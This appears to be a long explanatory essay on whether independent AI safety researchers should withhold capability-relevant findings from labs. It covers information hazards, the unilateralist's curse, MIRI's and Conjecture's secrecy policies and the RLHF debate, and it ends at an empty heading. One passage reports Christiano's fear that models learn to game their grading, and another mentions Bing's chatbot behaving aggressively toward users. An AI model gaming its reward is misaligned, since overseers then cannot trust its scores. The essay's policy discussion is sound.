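# Should independent researchers withhold capability-relevant insights from AI labs?

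## What outside researchers know, and the ways to share it or hold it back

Many people who study artificial intelligence work outside the companies that build the most capable systems, at universities, at nonprofits or alone. Much of their research is about safety, meaning how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to find out what goes on inside them. Some of it also produces ideas that would make the systems more capable. Since at least 2018, when one research nonprofit decided to keep most of its results private, people who worry about AI risk have disagreed about whether researchers should share such ideas.

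Suppose a doctoral student is studying the components of a small language model, only to understand how it keeps track of who did what in a sentence. A language model is a network of numerical settings, and training is the long and costly process in which computers adjust those settings until the network predicts text well. The student notices that one group of components spends much of training learning a simple pattern that a programmer could put in by hand at the start. With the pattern in place, the model reaches the same quality with a fifth less computation. If the saving held for large models, a company could get a quarter more training from the same budget (1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25), and more training generally gives a more capable model.

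This discovery is a *capability-relevant insight*, an idea, method or result that would help someone build a more capable AI system, even if that was not the finder's goal. The student is an *independent researcher*, someone who does AI research outside the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the *labs*; the term excludes university laboratories. The student also does not know how good the idea is, because tricks that work on small models often fail on large ones, and a full test needs computing power that few people outside a lab can pay for.

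### Why safety research produces such ideas

Knowing how a machine works helps people control it and build a better one. Interpretability, the student's field, is the study of what computations a trained network performs. A finding may itself be an improvement, as in the student's case, or it may give an engineer elsewhere the idea for one. It may also lead to a tool for spotting faults early, so that a team can try more designs in a month. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, counts the study of attention mechanisms (the parts of a language model that relate each word to the others) among the work that has led to fundamental improvements.

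Other safety research is more abstract, and its consequences are harder to foresee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning AI with human intentions. In its *2018 Update* (2018), it compared a possible theory of alignment to interval arithmetic and to probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and if a theory of alignment turned out to be similar, MIRI would want to share it as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was heavily used by the people who discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier with little thought for it. A theory of alignment like that might lead to new ways of making AI more capable five or ten years later,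 and MIRI thought it very difficult to predict which other ideas a given insight would make possible.

Comments on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bear on how often a safety researcher ends up in the student's position. One commenter described the theory of neural networks as "all one tech tree", meaning that whoever understands a network well enough to align it also understands it well enough to improve it, much as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. Another replied that improving training is hard, that many people are already trying, and that someone who isn't trying probably won't do it by accident. The two views are closer than they sound, because the first commenter also thought that interpretability had so far revealed too little to do much for capabilities or safety. If that is right, the dilemma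 was rare at the time and will become more common as the field succeeds. According to the post, a few publishing decisions account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor papers without harm can infer little about a major sixth.

### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for knowledge of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition is so broad that if a job applicant loses to a rival who knew more, the rival's knowledge counts as a hazard to the loser. Calling an insight an information hazard therefore does not settle whether anyone should keep quiet about it, and Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

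His finer distinctions are more useful to the student. A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as a weapon's blueprint; here it would be the student's code. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer without such detail. One sentence about which components to set by hand might be enough for an engineer at a lab. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to something already public. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the internal rules of an AI safety company, covers the whole range. Its examples of what employees must not leak include code that trains networks faster, a technique that does so, and a theory that leads to such techniques. They also include the mere fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in using, a published speed-up. There are many published speed-ups, and an engineer would save a lot of time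 by knowing which of them a competent team had picked.

Withholding an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and look harder for it. A student who abruptly stops talking about a promising project, for example, could prompt that inference.

On internet forums, people shortened Bostrom's term to "infohazard" and used it both for information that harms whoever learns it, such as the ending of a novel they are still reading, and for information that harms society once many people have it. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, by Liu and Writer, explains that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word *exfohazard* for the second kind. Its examples include knowledge that would make an uncontrolled AI easier to build. Knowing about the cheaper training run doesn't harm the student, so if that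 knowledge is dangerous at all, it is an exfohazard.

### From publication to silence

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, remind labs that they can choose what to release, to whom and when, so release is never "all or nothing". An individual with a single idea has much the same freedom. The table lists the choices from most open to least.

| What the researcher does | Who learns the idea | Can the researcher take it back? |
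|---|---|---|
| Publishes | Anyone, including every lab | No |
| Publishes late or in part | Anyone, but later or with gaps | No, though the unpublished part stays under control |
| Circulates it privately | A chosen group, and anyone its members tell | Only by asking the group to keep quiet |
| Offers it to one lab | That lab's staff, and perhaps their later employers | No |
| Offers it on conditions | A lab that accepts; others may learn that an idea exists | Yes until the handover, then no |
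| Tells nobody | The researcher | Yes, at any time, but the delay is permanent |

Publication includes more than journal articles. Conjecture counts forum posts and open chat channels as public, and tells staff to assume that anything shared there will stay public permanently. One researcher may not be able to keep an idea private by withholding it. If several people have the same idea, the one most optimistic about sharing it can release it for all of them, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

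Researchers lose credit when they delay publication, and a doctoral student's career depends on credit. Wasil and colleagues suggest that labs store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A similar record would let the student prove later who had the idea first. Publishing only part of a finding is also hard. The student could describe how the model tracks the roles in a sentence and leave out the remark about training costs, but a reader who knows the field may work out the missing step.

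A secret shared privately stays secret only if everyone who knows it keeps it. If thirty people each have an independent 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is about 21 percent. For five people it is 77 percent. Conjecture therefore requires a written list of names for each secret project, and advises staff to make little use of its looser "private" category, where the group is not clearly defined. *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, another forum post, goes further and holds that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everybody. That is too strict if the researcher only wants a year's delay, since an unstable secret can last a year. Closed circles also exclude people, even when nobody leaks. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, on the related question of where to discuss new ways that AI might do harm, concedes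 that researchers with no tie to a major organisation would lose access to the latest thinking, and many independent researchers have no such tie.

Telling one lab first resembles a respected practice in computer security. As Liu and Writer note, people who find a flaw in a program often warn the company before they tell the public. The comparison is limited because a software company can repair the flaw, while a lab that learns of a cheaper way to train models has nothing to repair and a reason to train a bigger one.

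*Conditional sharing* means offering an insight only to those who meet a stated requirement about their conduct. For instance, a researcher could require a lab to let outside experts test a model before release, and refuse to share with a lab that won't. Once the researcher has shared the insight, they lose this leverage unless the lab has signed an enforceable agreement or also wants their next idea. Conditional sharing differs from choosing a recipient one already trusts. When MIRI closed its research, for example, it kept open the option of sharing particular findings with groups strongly committed to security and the common good.

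The last row of the table is *withholding*, which means keeping an insight from publication and from labs, either temporarily or permanently. A researcher who tells a few trusted colleagues but no lab is also withholding. Wasil and colleagues stress that a researcher who waits can still share an insight later, but cannot take it back once it is shared. This favours waiting when the consequences are very uncertain. However, MIRI listed among the drawbacks of its own policy that late release leaves others less time to build on a result, and that somebody may meanwhile find it independently. If a lab finds it, the student can still publish, but can no longer choose whether to keep the insight from that lab.

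### Slowing AI, keeping an idea from the careless, and gaining influence

People hold ideas back for different reasons, and much argument about the practice goes wrong because the two sides have different reasons in mind.

If a researcher wants to slow AI progress as a whole, the only benefit of withholding an idea is to delay when the first lab starts using it, so sharing it with a careful lab is no better than sharing it with a reckless one. If some lab would have found the same saving in six months, the student's silence delays that saving by at most six months, while every other source of progress continues.

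Someone else may be content for AI to advance and want only to keep the idea from careless users. Wasil and colleagues argue that indiscriminate release disproportionately favours incautious developers, and that tighter sharing could widen the top labs' lead and give them more time for safety research. A researcher who accepts this might give the cheaper training method to the lab with the best record, which someone trying to slow the whole field would not do. The argument depends on the leading labs being fairly responsible, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge.

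A third aim is to influence a lab by offering it the idea in return for a change in conduct. This works only if the lab wants the idea, cannot easily get it elsewhere, and believes the researcher will hand it over in return. A researcher who has already published the idea, or would never share it, therefore has nothing to bargain with. When the bargain succeeds, the lab trains its models more cheaply. This speeds up AI somewhat, which is a drawback for a researcher who also wants it to slow down.

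Researchers with these different aims can behave the same way. If three researchers decline to tell a lab about a training method, one might refuse no matter what the lab did, another might be waiting for a safer lab to ask, and the third might be waiting for an offer. The lab has a reason to change its conduct only if it knows it is dealing with the third.

### Three answers, and the facts that divide them

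Advocates of withholding by default would have the student say nothing unless there is a specific reason to expect that release will help safety. Advocates of free sharing would have the student publish, because safety research needs many contributors and the labs already employ many people to look for such savings. Advocates of conditional sharing would have the student offer the idea only to labs that meet a stated requirement for their behaviour.

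Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. One is *replaceability*, how likely a lab is to get the same idea without this researcher, by finding it or by hearing it from someone else. When replaceability is high, staying silent delays the lab only a little, and setting conditions on sharing gives the researcher little influence. Another is the researcher's *leverage*, the most a lab would give up for the idea, which limits what the researcher can ask for in return. It also matters whether scientists who agree to keep quiet do so when each of them could gain by publishing first, and whether openness helps safety researchers more than it helps the labs. Conditional sharing depends on whether companies change their conduct when an outsider requires it in exchange for something they want, and whether the outsider could find out if they had.

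## The case for withholding by default

Most scientists publish a result unless they have a reason not to. In November 2018 MIRI reversed that default for its own staff with a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all of its findings, in a field where researchers routinely post papers online before peer review.

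### MIRI's reasons

Much of MIRI's argument rested on uncertainty about whether its theory of alignment would turn out harmless, like interval arithmetic, or useful for capabilities, like probability theory. Finding out might take years, so MIRI favoured delay, possibly very long delay. But this worry applies only if other people have years to build on the theory. If the methods of 2018 were already close to producing human-level AI, a new theory would come too late to do much for capabilities, and its main use would be in safety. MIRI accepted this point but kept the policy, because its staff disagreed about how much time was left and it did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens the case for hiding abstract theory but not the case for hiding the student's cheaper way to train a model, which a lab could try within weeks.

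MIRI also withheld research by default so that its researchers could think more freely. Staff reported that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. Someone who intends to publish everything tends to avoid ideas that are only probably safe, and MIRI suspected that these included many of the deep ideas it was looking for. It set up closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long and tedious process. Researchers could therefore discuss an idea with colleagues before judging whether it was safe to publish. They said that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged more widely.

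This evidence is thin because it consists of a small group's reports about itself. It also supports a milder policy than withholding, in which a team thinks in private, reviews what it has found, and then publishes nearly all of it.

MIRI also thought that outsiders would lose little by not seeing its work. It compared that work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines of equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Engineers had no use for logical induction, for example, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. But notes too confused to help a safety researcher are probably too confused to help a lab. If so, keeping early work secret does little harm but also gives little protection, and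 the important decision is whether to publish once the ideas have been worked out clearly.

### Extending the argument to interpretability

MIRI's theory was far from what the labs were building. Interpretability is much closer, and some people who admire the field think its researchers should eventually stop publishing openly. They think secrecy now would stunt a field that needs to grow and has so far found little of use to a lab. But they expect its researchers to find serious ways to make AI more powerful before they learn enough to make it safe. They want researchers to start restricting their results before then, sharing them only among groups that have promised not to use them to advance capabilities. They would rather open capabilities research became private first.

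Researchers would have to start withholding their findings shortly before the field's most important results, and nobody can predict when those will come. The clearest warning would be a lab using an interpretability finding to train a better model, but by then the finding would be public.

The strictest advocates would keep nearly all ideas about AI among trusted alignment researchers, starting now. Their test is whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and they think very few ideas pass. One reason is that a developer who gets the design of a safe system slightly wrong may still end up with a powerful but unsafe one. They also reject the excuse that a single post makes little difference, because even a small push in the wrong direction makes things worse. They concede that alignment research would become harder if its researchers stopped talking in public, and that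 no good infrastructure for private sharing exists. They advise researchers without trusted contacts, a group that includes many independent researchers, to keep their ideas to themselves.

### Does the imbalance of numbers favour silence?

Far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so any published idea has many more potential users on the capabilities side. Advocates of withholding rely heavily on this imbalance. They argue that if safety has to be ready before dangerous AI arrives, capabilities researchers should get as little help as possible.

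The same imbalance also supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and all are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would go about 10 percent faster, so safety research that merely spills over into capabilities should normally add less than that. But silence could slow safety research, because people would repeat each other's work and get less criticism. Even if open safety research sped up capabilities by the full 10 percent, silence would improve safety's pace relative to capabilities only if it slowed safety research by less than about 9 percent (1 divided by 1.1 is 0.91). A rule that stopped most public discussion could easily slow it by more than that.

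This calculation is about averages, and advocates can answer that the harm comes from exceptions. Their favourite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers interested in safety helped to develop it, and OpenAI used it to turn a program that continued text into a product that many people wanted. People still dispute how much sooner that product arrived because of the researchers' work. But if a few ideas cause most of the harm, the sensible policy is to look hard for those few, because a rule that covers everything is a wasteful way to catch them.

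Advocates also point out that publication is irreversible. This argument for waiting is strongest when the researcher will learn something in the meantime. MIRI expected to learn where its theory led. The student with the cheaper training method may learn very little by waiting, because only a lab could afford to test whether the saving holds for large models.

### The unilateralist's curse

The irreversibility of release matters more when several people hold the same idea. Suppose ten researchers have found it independently and releasing it would do harm. Each judges the matter alone, with a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The idea stays private only if all ten judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. This leaves a 65 percent chance that at least one of them releases it. That chance is 19 percent with two researchers and 88 percent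 with twenty.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the general form. Let V be the true value of releasing the idea, which is negative if release does harm. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If p is the probability that the error makes a harmful release look beneficial, and N is the number of people, then

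P(someone releases it) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The researchers in this model are unselfish, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But a researcher who is too pessimistic stays silent along with the others, while one who is too optimistic decides the outcome for everyone by disclosing. Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than the information would.

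The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Researchers who read the same forums and trust the same colleagues will often make the same mistake, which lowers the chance that at least one of them releases the insight. If all ten always reach the same judgement, the chance of release is 10 percent, the same as for one person.

One person's silence also achieves little. If one of the ten vows never to release the idea, whatever they come to think of it, the chance that it gets out falls from 65 percent to 61 percent. The curse is therefore a better argument for a shared rule than for individual restraint, and Bostrom and colleagues draw that conclusion. They propose that people in this position talk to one another, take a vote, or, if they can't do either, imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. However, researchers who disagree about whether to reveal an idea may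 have to reveal it to discuss it.

A researcher can also correct for the curse on their own, by estimating the idea's value on the assumption that everyone else who has it has decided against release. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true values of ideas and the errors in judging them both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who knows that nobody else has the idea should release it if their estimate is above zero. If one other person has it, the estimate should be above 0.54, and if three others have it, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the related point that, among people able to act alone, the curse affects only those who fail to allow for it. The correction is hard to apply in practice because a researcher rarely knows how many other people have had the idea.

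*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a social rule in the same spirit. A researcher would not share anything that would be dangerous if a colleague's view of AI risk were correct, even if the researcher thinks the colleague is wrong. The rule exempts anything the researcher already knew or later discovers without the colleague's help. Without some exception, one anxious person could put a whole subject off limits. But this one exempts the people who create the curse, those who find an idea independently.

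The main objection to the argument is that past experience does not clearly favour Bostrom and colleagues' rule. They concede this themselves, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses the concession. Much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a push towards it did some good. The reply has some force here, because science now rewards originality and being first, and a doctoral student who needs publications is under little pressure to be too quiet.

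### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

People who agree to keep an idea private may still leak it. Conjecture based its rules on the observation that trust does not scale. If thirty people are each 95 percent reliable, the chance that they all keep a secret is 21 percent. That chance rises to 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, and falls to 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. For an even chance, each would have to be about 97.7 percent reliable. Conjecture therefore restricted secrets within the company as well, and told employees to share them only with people who needed them for their work.

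Conjecture's rules put every project into one of three tiers: secret (for named individuals), private (for loosely defined groups) or public. The written list for each secret or private project also recorded which details its members could discuss more widely. A coordinator, at first the chief executive, Connor Leahy, had access to everything and settled doubtful cases. Any employee could ask for a project to start as a secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. Anything new that could conceivably advance capabilities had to start as a secret. Staff had to share secrets in speech where possible, and anyone who leaked information deliberately, including senior managers, would be fired.

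Conjecture made opening a project much harder than closing one. Every member and the coordinator had to agree before a secret project could become private. Making a private project public required agreement from every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, so any one member could block publication. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when one person can block a plan. If ten members each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless idea for a dangerous one, there is a 65 percent chance that somebody blocks it. Conjecture chose this bias knowingly, because it feared that a leak could be catastrophic. The choice makes sense if a wrongful release does far more harm than a wrongful silence, which is doubtful for a typical interpretability result.

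Secrecy was also hard on the people who practised it. Conjecture noted that its staff were mostly immigrants and generally young, that they socialised mostly with colleagues, and that much of their conversation was about projects. It regarded loneliness as a security problem too, since a stressed or isolated employee is more likely to talk. It considered giving people some work they could discuss, and letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret without the technical details. A researcher who works alone has no employer to arrange this and often no colleague to tell.

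### What became of the two policies

When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. MIRI had already listed the drawbacks it expected. It would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers. Visitors and outside scientists would give it less feedback, and its discoveries would do less to speed up other people's work. Donors would see less of what they were paying for, and secrecy would take effort and strain relationships. MIRI considered the loss of collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems a real drawback, but still expected its research to go significantly faster overall.

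MIRI's main private project was a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align. It was meant as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's settings during training. In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected this research to end soon. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because progress had been too slow.

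The evidence doesn't show that secrecy caused MIRI's research to fail. Soares was unsure whether the cause was the way MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Most attempts to find new foundations for a science fail, including public ones. MIRI had feared that secrecy would reduce donations, but a lack of money did not stop it. Donors gave about $6.4 million in 2020, and MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser. It also published several pieces of theory that year, though it kept most of its other work private by default.

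The benefits are even harder to assess than the costs. Outsiders cannot know whether MIRI withheld an idea that would have helped a lab, because a project that had produced nothing useful would have looked the same to them. Outside researchers also had no chance to find any flaw in the theory or learn which approaches to avoid. The episode therefore produced much less data about withholding than Clark had hoped for.

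Conjecture published its rules partly in the hope that others would adopt them. In *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that many people had praised the policy but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, though they knew of one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, labs kept releasing more capable models and showed no sign of slowing down. Anthropic has described a weaker practice, in which it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI and sends difficult cases to a formal review.

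Leahy and colleagues also judged that most of Conjecture's work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They concluded that they were publishing too little and decided to publish faster and with less polish, while still withholding anything hazardous. Conversations with other interpretability researchers had convinced them that short, unpublished experiments contained a great deal of useful knowledge. They blamed the earlier delays on excessive polishing, done partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment, rather than on the company's unusually strict secrecy rules.

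Both organisations' leaders have since put more effort into changing government policy. In 2023 MIRI began prioritising policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from such AI. An international halt would bind the labs' own researchers, who produce capability-relevant insights every day whether or not outsiders withhold theirs.

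## The case for publishing and sharing freely

By 2023, some people who shared MIRI's fear of powerful AI thought MIRI's caution had spread too far. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay from that year, described alignment researchers as "becoming paralyzed" by the fear that anything they did would bring such AI closer. ("Timelines" are forecasts of when it will arrive.) The essay does not oppose every attempt to slow AI down. A government ban would bind everyone within its reach, and a pact between the leading labs would bind those labs, but one researcher's decision not to publish doesn't require anyone else to slow down. Such decisions can add up to a modest delay at most, and the essay does not estimate how long it would be.

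### What silence costs safety research

MIRI had expected to lose feedback and recruits because of secrecy. According to the essay, secrecy also distorts what people study. Promising alignment work usually has some use for capabilities, so researchers who avoid anything with such a use may be left with only harmless but unproductive topics.

The essay quotes one person involved in MIRI's research who thought in hindsight that MIRI had been too cautious. MIRI's staff had held back even in private conversations with other alignment researchers. They believed that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for capabilities as well as alignment, and that it would spread through those researchers to OpenAI. The person thought MIRI "didn't have enough evidence to believe this".

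How much secrecy harms a field depends on how that field makes progress. A small closed group might manage well enough if interpretability advances through a few brilliant insights. Secrecy does far more harm if the field advances through software, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and contribute small fixes. Some defenders of openness would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, every developer had a good standard tool for looking inside their own models.

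Publication also attracts researchers. Academics and doctoral students will publish on some topic regardless, and an exciting interpretability paper may draw them away from capabilities research. Sceptics reply that the same paper may inspire an engineer to design a better network, and that invitation-only workshops could recruit researchers without spreading the ideas as widely.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, wrote the longest reply to the essay. He accepted most of these drawbacks but rejected any blanket rule. He described a case the essay had left out, in which a researcher has an idea that anyone building human-level AI would have to discover. Byrnes would not publish such an idea, and he called silence a "clear win" in such cases. If the idea is right, somebody else will publish it sooner or later, and he can then talk freely about the safety work that depends on it.

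Whether he is right depends on what is delaying the labs. If they lack only the idea, withholding it for a year delays dangerous AI by a year. Safety work that depends on the idea starts a year later but has as much time as before, and all other safety work gains a year. If the labs are also waiting for something else, such as more computing power, dangerous AI arrives on the same date and the safety work that depends on the idea loses a year. By this reasoning, the student's cheaper training method is a good candidate for withholding, because it eases a shortage of computing power and hardly any safety work depends on it.

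In the discussion that followed, the essayist went further and advised most people to stop thinking about timelines altogether. The essayist argued that people fear doing harm more than they value doing good, so they take seriously a vague risk of speeding up AI but dismiss equally vague benefits to safety. Byrnes answered that some actions speed AI up a great deal for a tiny benefit, and that someone who won't think about timelines can't identify them. He decides case by case what to publish, finds it stressful, and says he will never know whether he decided correctly.

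The essayist also pointed out that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two professors who warn about AI, have authority because they published AI research for decades. A commenter thought that people trust them because they don't work for a leading lab. These explanations could both be true, in which case an independent researcher with a public record can do more to persuade governments than one without.

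### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

A safety method protects people only once those who train powerful models use it. The best-known safety method they have adopted is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains one model to predict how people would rate another model's answers, then trains that other model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

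Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI all involve people judging what a model does and training it on those judgements. Before 2017 most researchers he talked to considered this impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper difficulties, such as how people can judge work they don't understand. A working version let researchers study how the method fails. It also gave them tools for more ambitious proposals, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He also thought it unrealistic to hope that RLHF would go unused simply because nobody would think of it.

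He expected the harm to be small, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed AI up. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A critic who debated Christiano online thought RLHF had done much more harm than Christiano believed. The critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier model that had caused far less excitement, and that ChatGPT had then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar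 effect.

Christiano and his critic disagreed less once they used numbers. The critic believed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, but estimated the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the addition was between 2 and 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen, which is still under four months. Both estimates are guesses about the whole product, of which RLHF was one part.

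Soon afterwards Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved aggressively towards its users. Some observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took its failure as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a sellable chatbot. Others thought Microsoft had implemented the alternative badly.

Christiano found a different objection more persuasive. Most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so he could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked on smaller models. This weakens his claim that starting early on RLHF helped safety a lot. The episode is also poor evidence about outsiders withholding insights, because Christiano developed the method inside a lab.

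In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the destructive power it would give its users, even if they controlled it perfectly. RLHF made chatbots acceptable to customers, governments and the press, and their success drew money and talent into the AI race. Militaries and criminals can also adapt the same techniques for their own purposes. If Nielsen is right, a safety method can do harm because it reaches the labs and works. He wants researchers to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds strength elsewhere, above all in governance and defence. Researchers who choose their projects this way will seldom have an insight worth withholding.

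Labs also choose which methods to adopt. Without regulation, a careful lab may adopt a safety test that slows it down while a reckless competitor ignores the test and pulls ahead. RLHF avoided this problem because it made products better. The safety methods that spread most easily are therefore likely to be those that also improve capabilities, and publishing the others may do little unless a government requires labs to use them.

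### Safety methods that labs keep to themselves

AI labs leave some of their safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, collected accounts from inside the companies. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that publishing there had come to require more approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Google DeepMind had reportedly put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers described a policy that favoured publishing safety work, though not all of it came out. The post suggests that commercial motives play a part, but it also acknowledges that much of the unpublished work may be unfinished or too minor to write up.

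When a lab keeps a safety method private, other labs build stronger models without it, and outside researchers waste time rediscovering it. The post concedes that publishing all safety research at once would help less careful labs catch up, but argues that the world would still be safer if every lab could use the same methods. Independent researchers can help by working out a lab's private safety method for themselves and publishing it, so that every other lab can use it.

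The argument is weaker for research that serves both safety and capabilities. One commenter pointed out that much of the labs' safety work is on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. This research is also quite useful for capabilities, so labs have a reason to keep it private. Labs might be able to exchange these findings privately through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, but independent researchers would not see them.

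Christiano's recent statements also separate safety methods from other advances. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless someone slows progress. He wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A student who published a cheaper way to train models would be working against that pause.

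Training rewards models for high scores, and Christiano fears that they are learning to game the grading, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In his 2023 defence of RLHF, he argued that researchers would learn about such failures by building the basic method and studying it. Researchers have since learned about them, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

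### Judging each result separately

Many researchers would rather decide case by case than always publish or always withhold. The forum post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, proposed comparing how much a result would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities. Researchers would publish a result widely if it could do little for capabilities, and would first show it to a few trusted people and organisations if it could do a lot.

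According to the post, fundamental discoveries about how networks work carry the most risk, because they may lead to better designs or training methods. Tools that only detect something inside a model carry less, and another example of a known kind of mechanism carries very little. Its advice to beginners working without a mentor is not to worry much, since their first project is unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

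A researcher needs a common unit to compare the two effects, and time is the natural choice. Suppose that publishing a result would bring a reliable lie detector for AI models two months closer, and dangerous AI one month closer. If the detector would arrive first either way, publication gives people an extra month to use it before dangerous AI arrives. If the two numbers were swapped, they would have a month less.

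Nobody can estimate those months with any confidence. Anthropic's research on induction heads is an example. Induction heads are parts of a language model that detect when a sequence of words is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. The research described how existing models worked, yet two later papers on more capable designs cited it as a core motivation. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, concern about one of these designs, H3, was among the reasons for the post on publishing. Commenters there doubted that H3 mattered much. Researchers have often tried to build extra structure into networks, but simpler designs with more computing power have done better, with a few important exceptions such as attention. The student's idea is an attempt of this kind, so it would probably fail on large models too.

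Some researchers want to measure how a new technique affects both safety and general capabilities. They would apply it to a model and record a safety score, such as how well it detects hidden malicious behaviour, along with the model's general performance. The technique would pass if it improved the safety score and left general performance unchanged. They complain that safety researchers too often ask others to trust their private judgement about consequences, which is a poor standard of evidence in a field where intuitions often fail.

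Measurement works best when the technique itself causes the harm, as with the student's method, which directly reduces the cost of training. It would not have flagged the induction heads research, which changed no model and affected capabilities only by giving other people ideas.

Safety benefits are no easier to predict. Some people in the debate expected interpretability to become useful for alignment and for capabilities at the same pace. If it does, the ratio of alignment benefit to capability benefit would be similar for most results, and the rule would seldom separate good publications from bad ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, and anyone who follows that advice will produce capability-relevant insights on purpose.

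One established interpretability researcher therefore suggests deciding earlier, when choosing a project, and usually avoiding projects whose results are likely to be too harmful to publish. This is sensible advice for planning, but it doesn't help the student, who came across the training method by accident.

### When publication helps defenders

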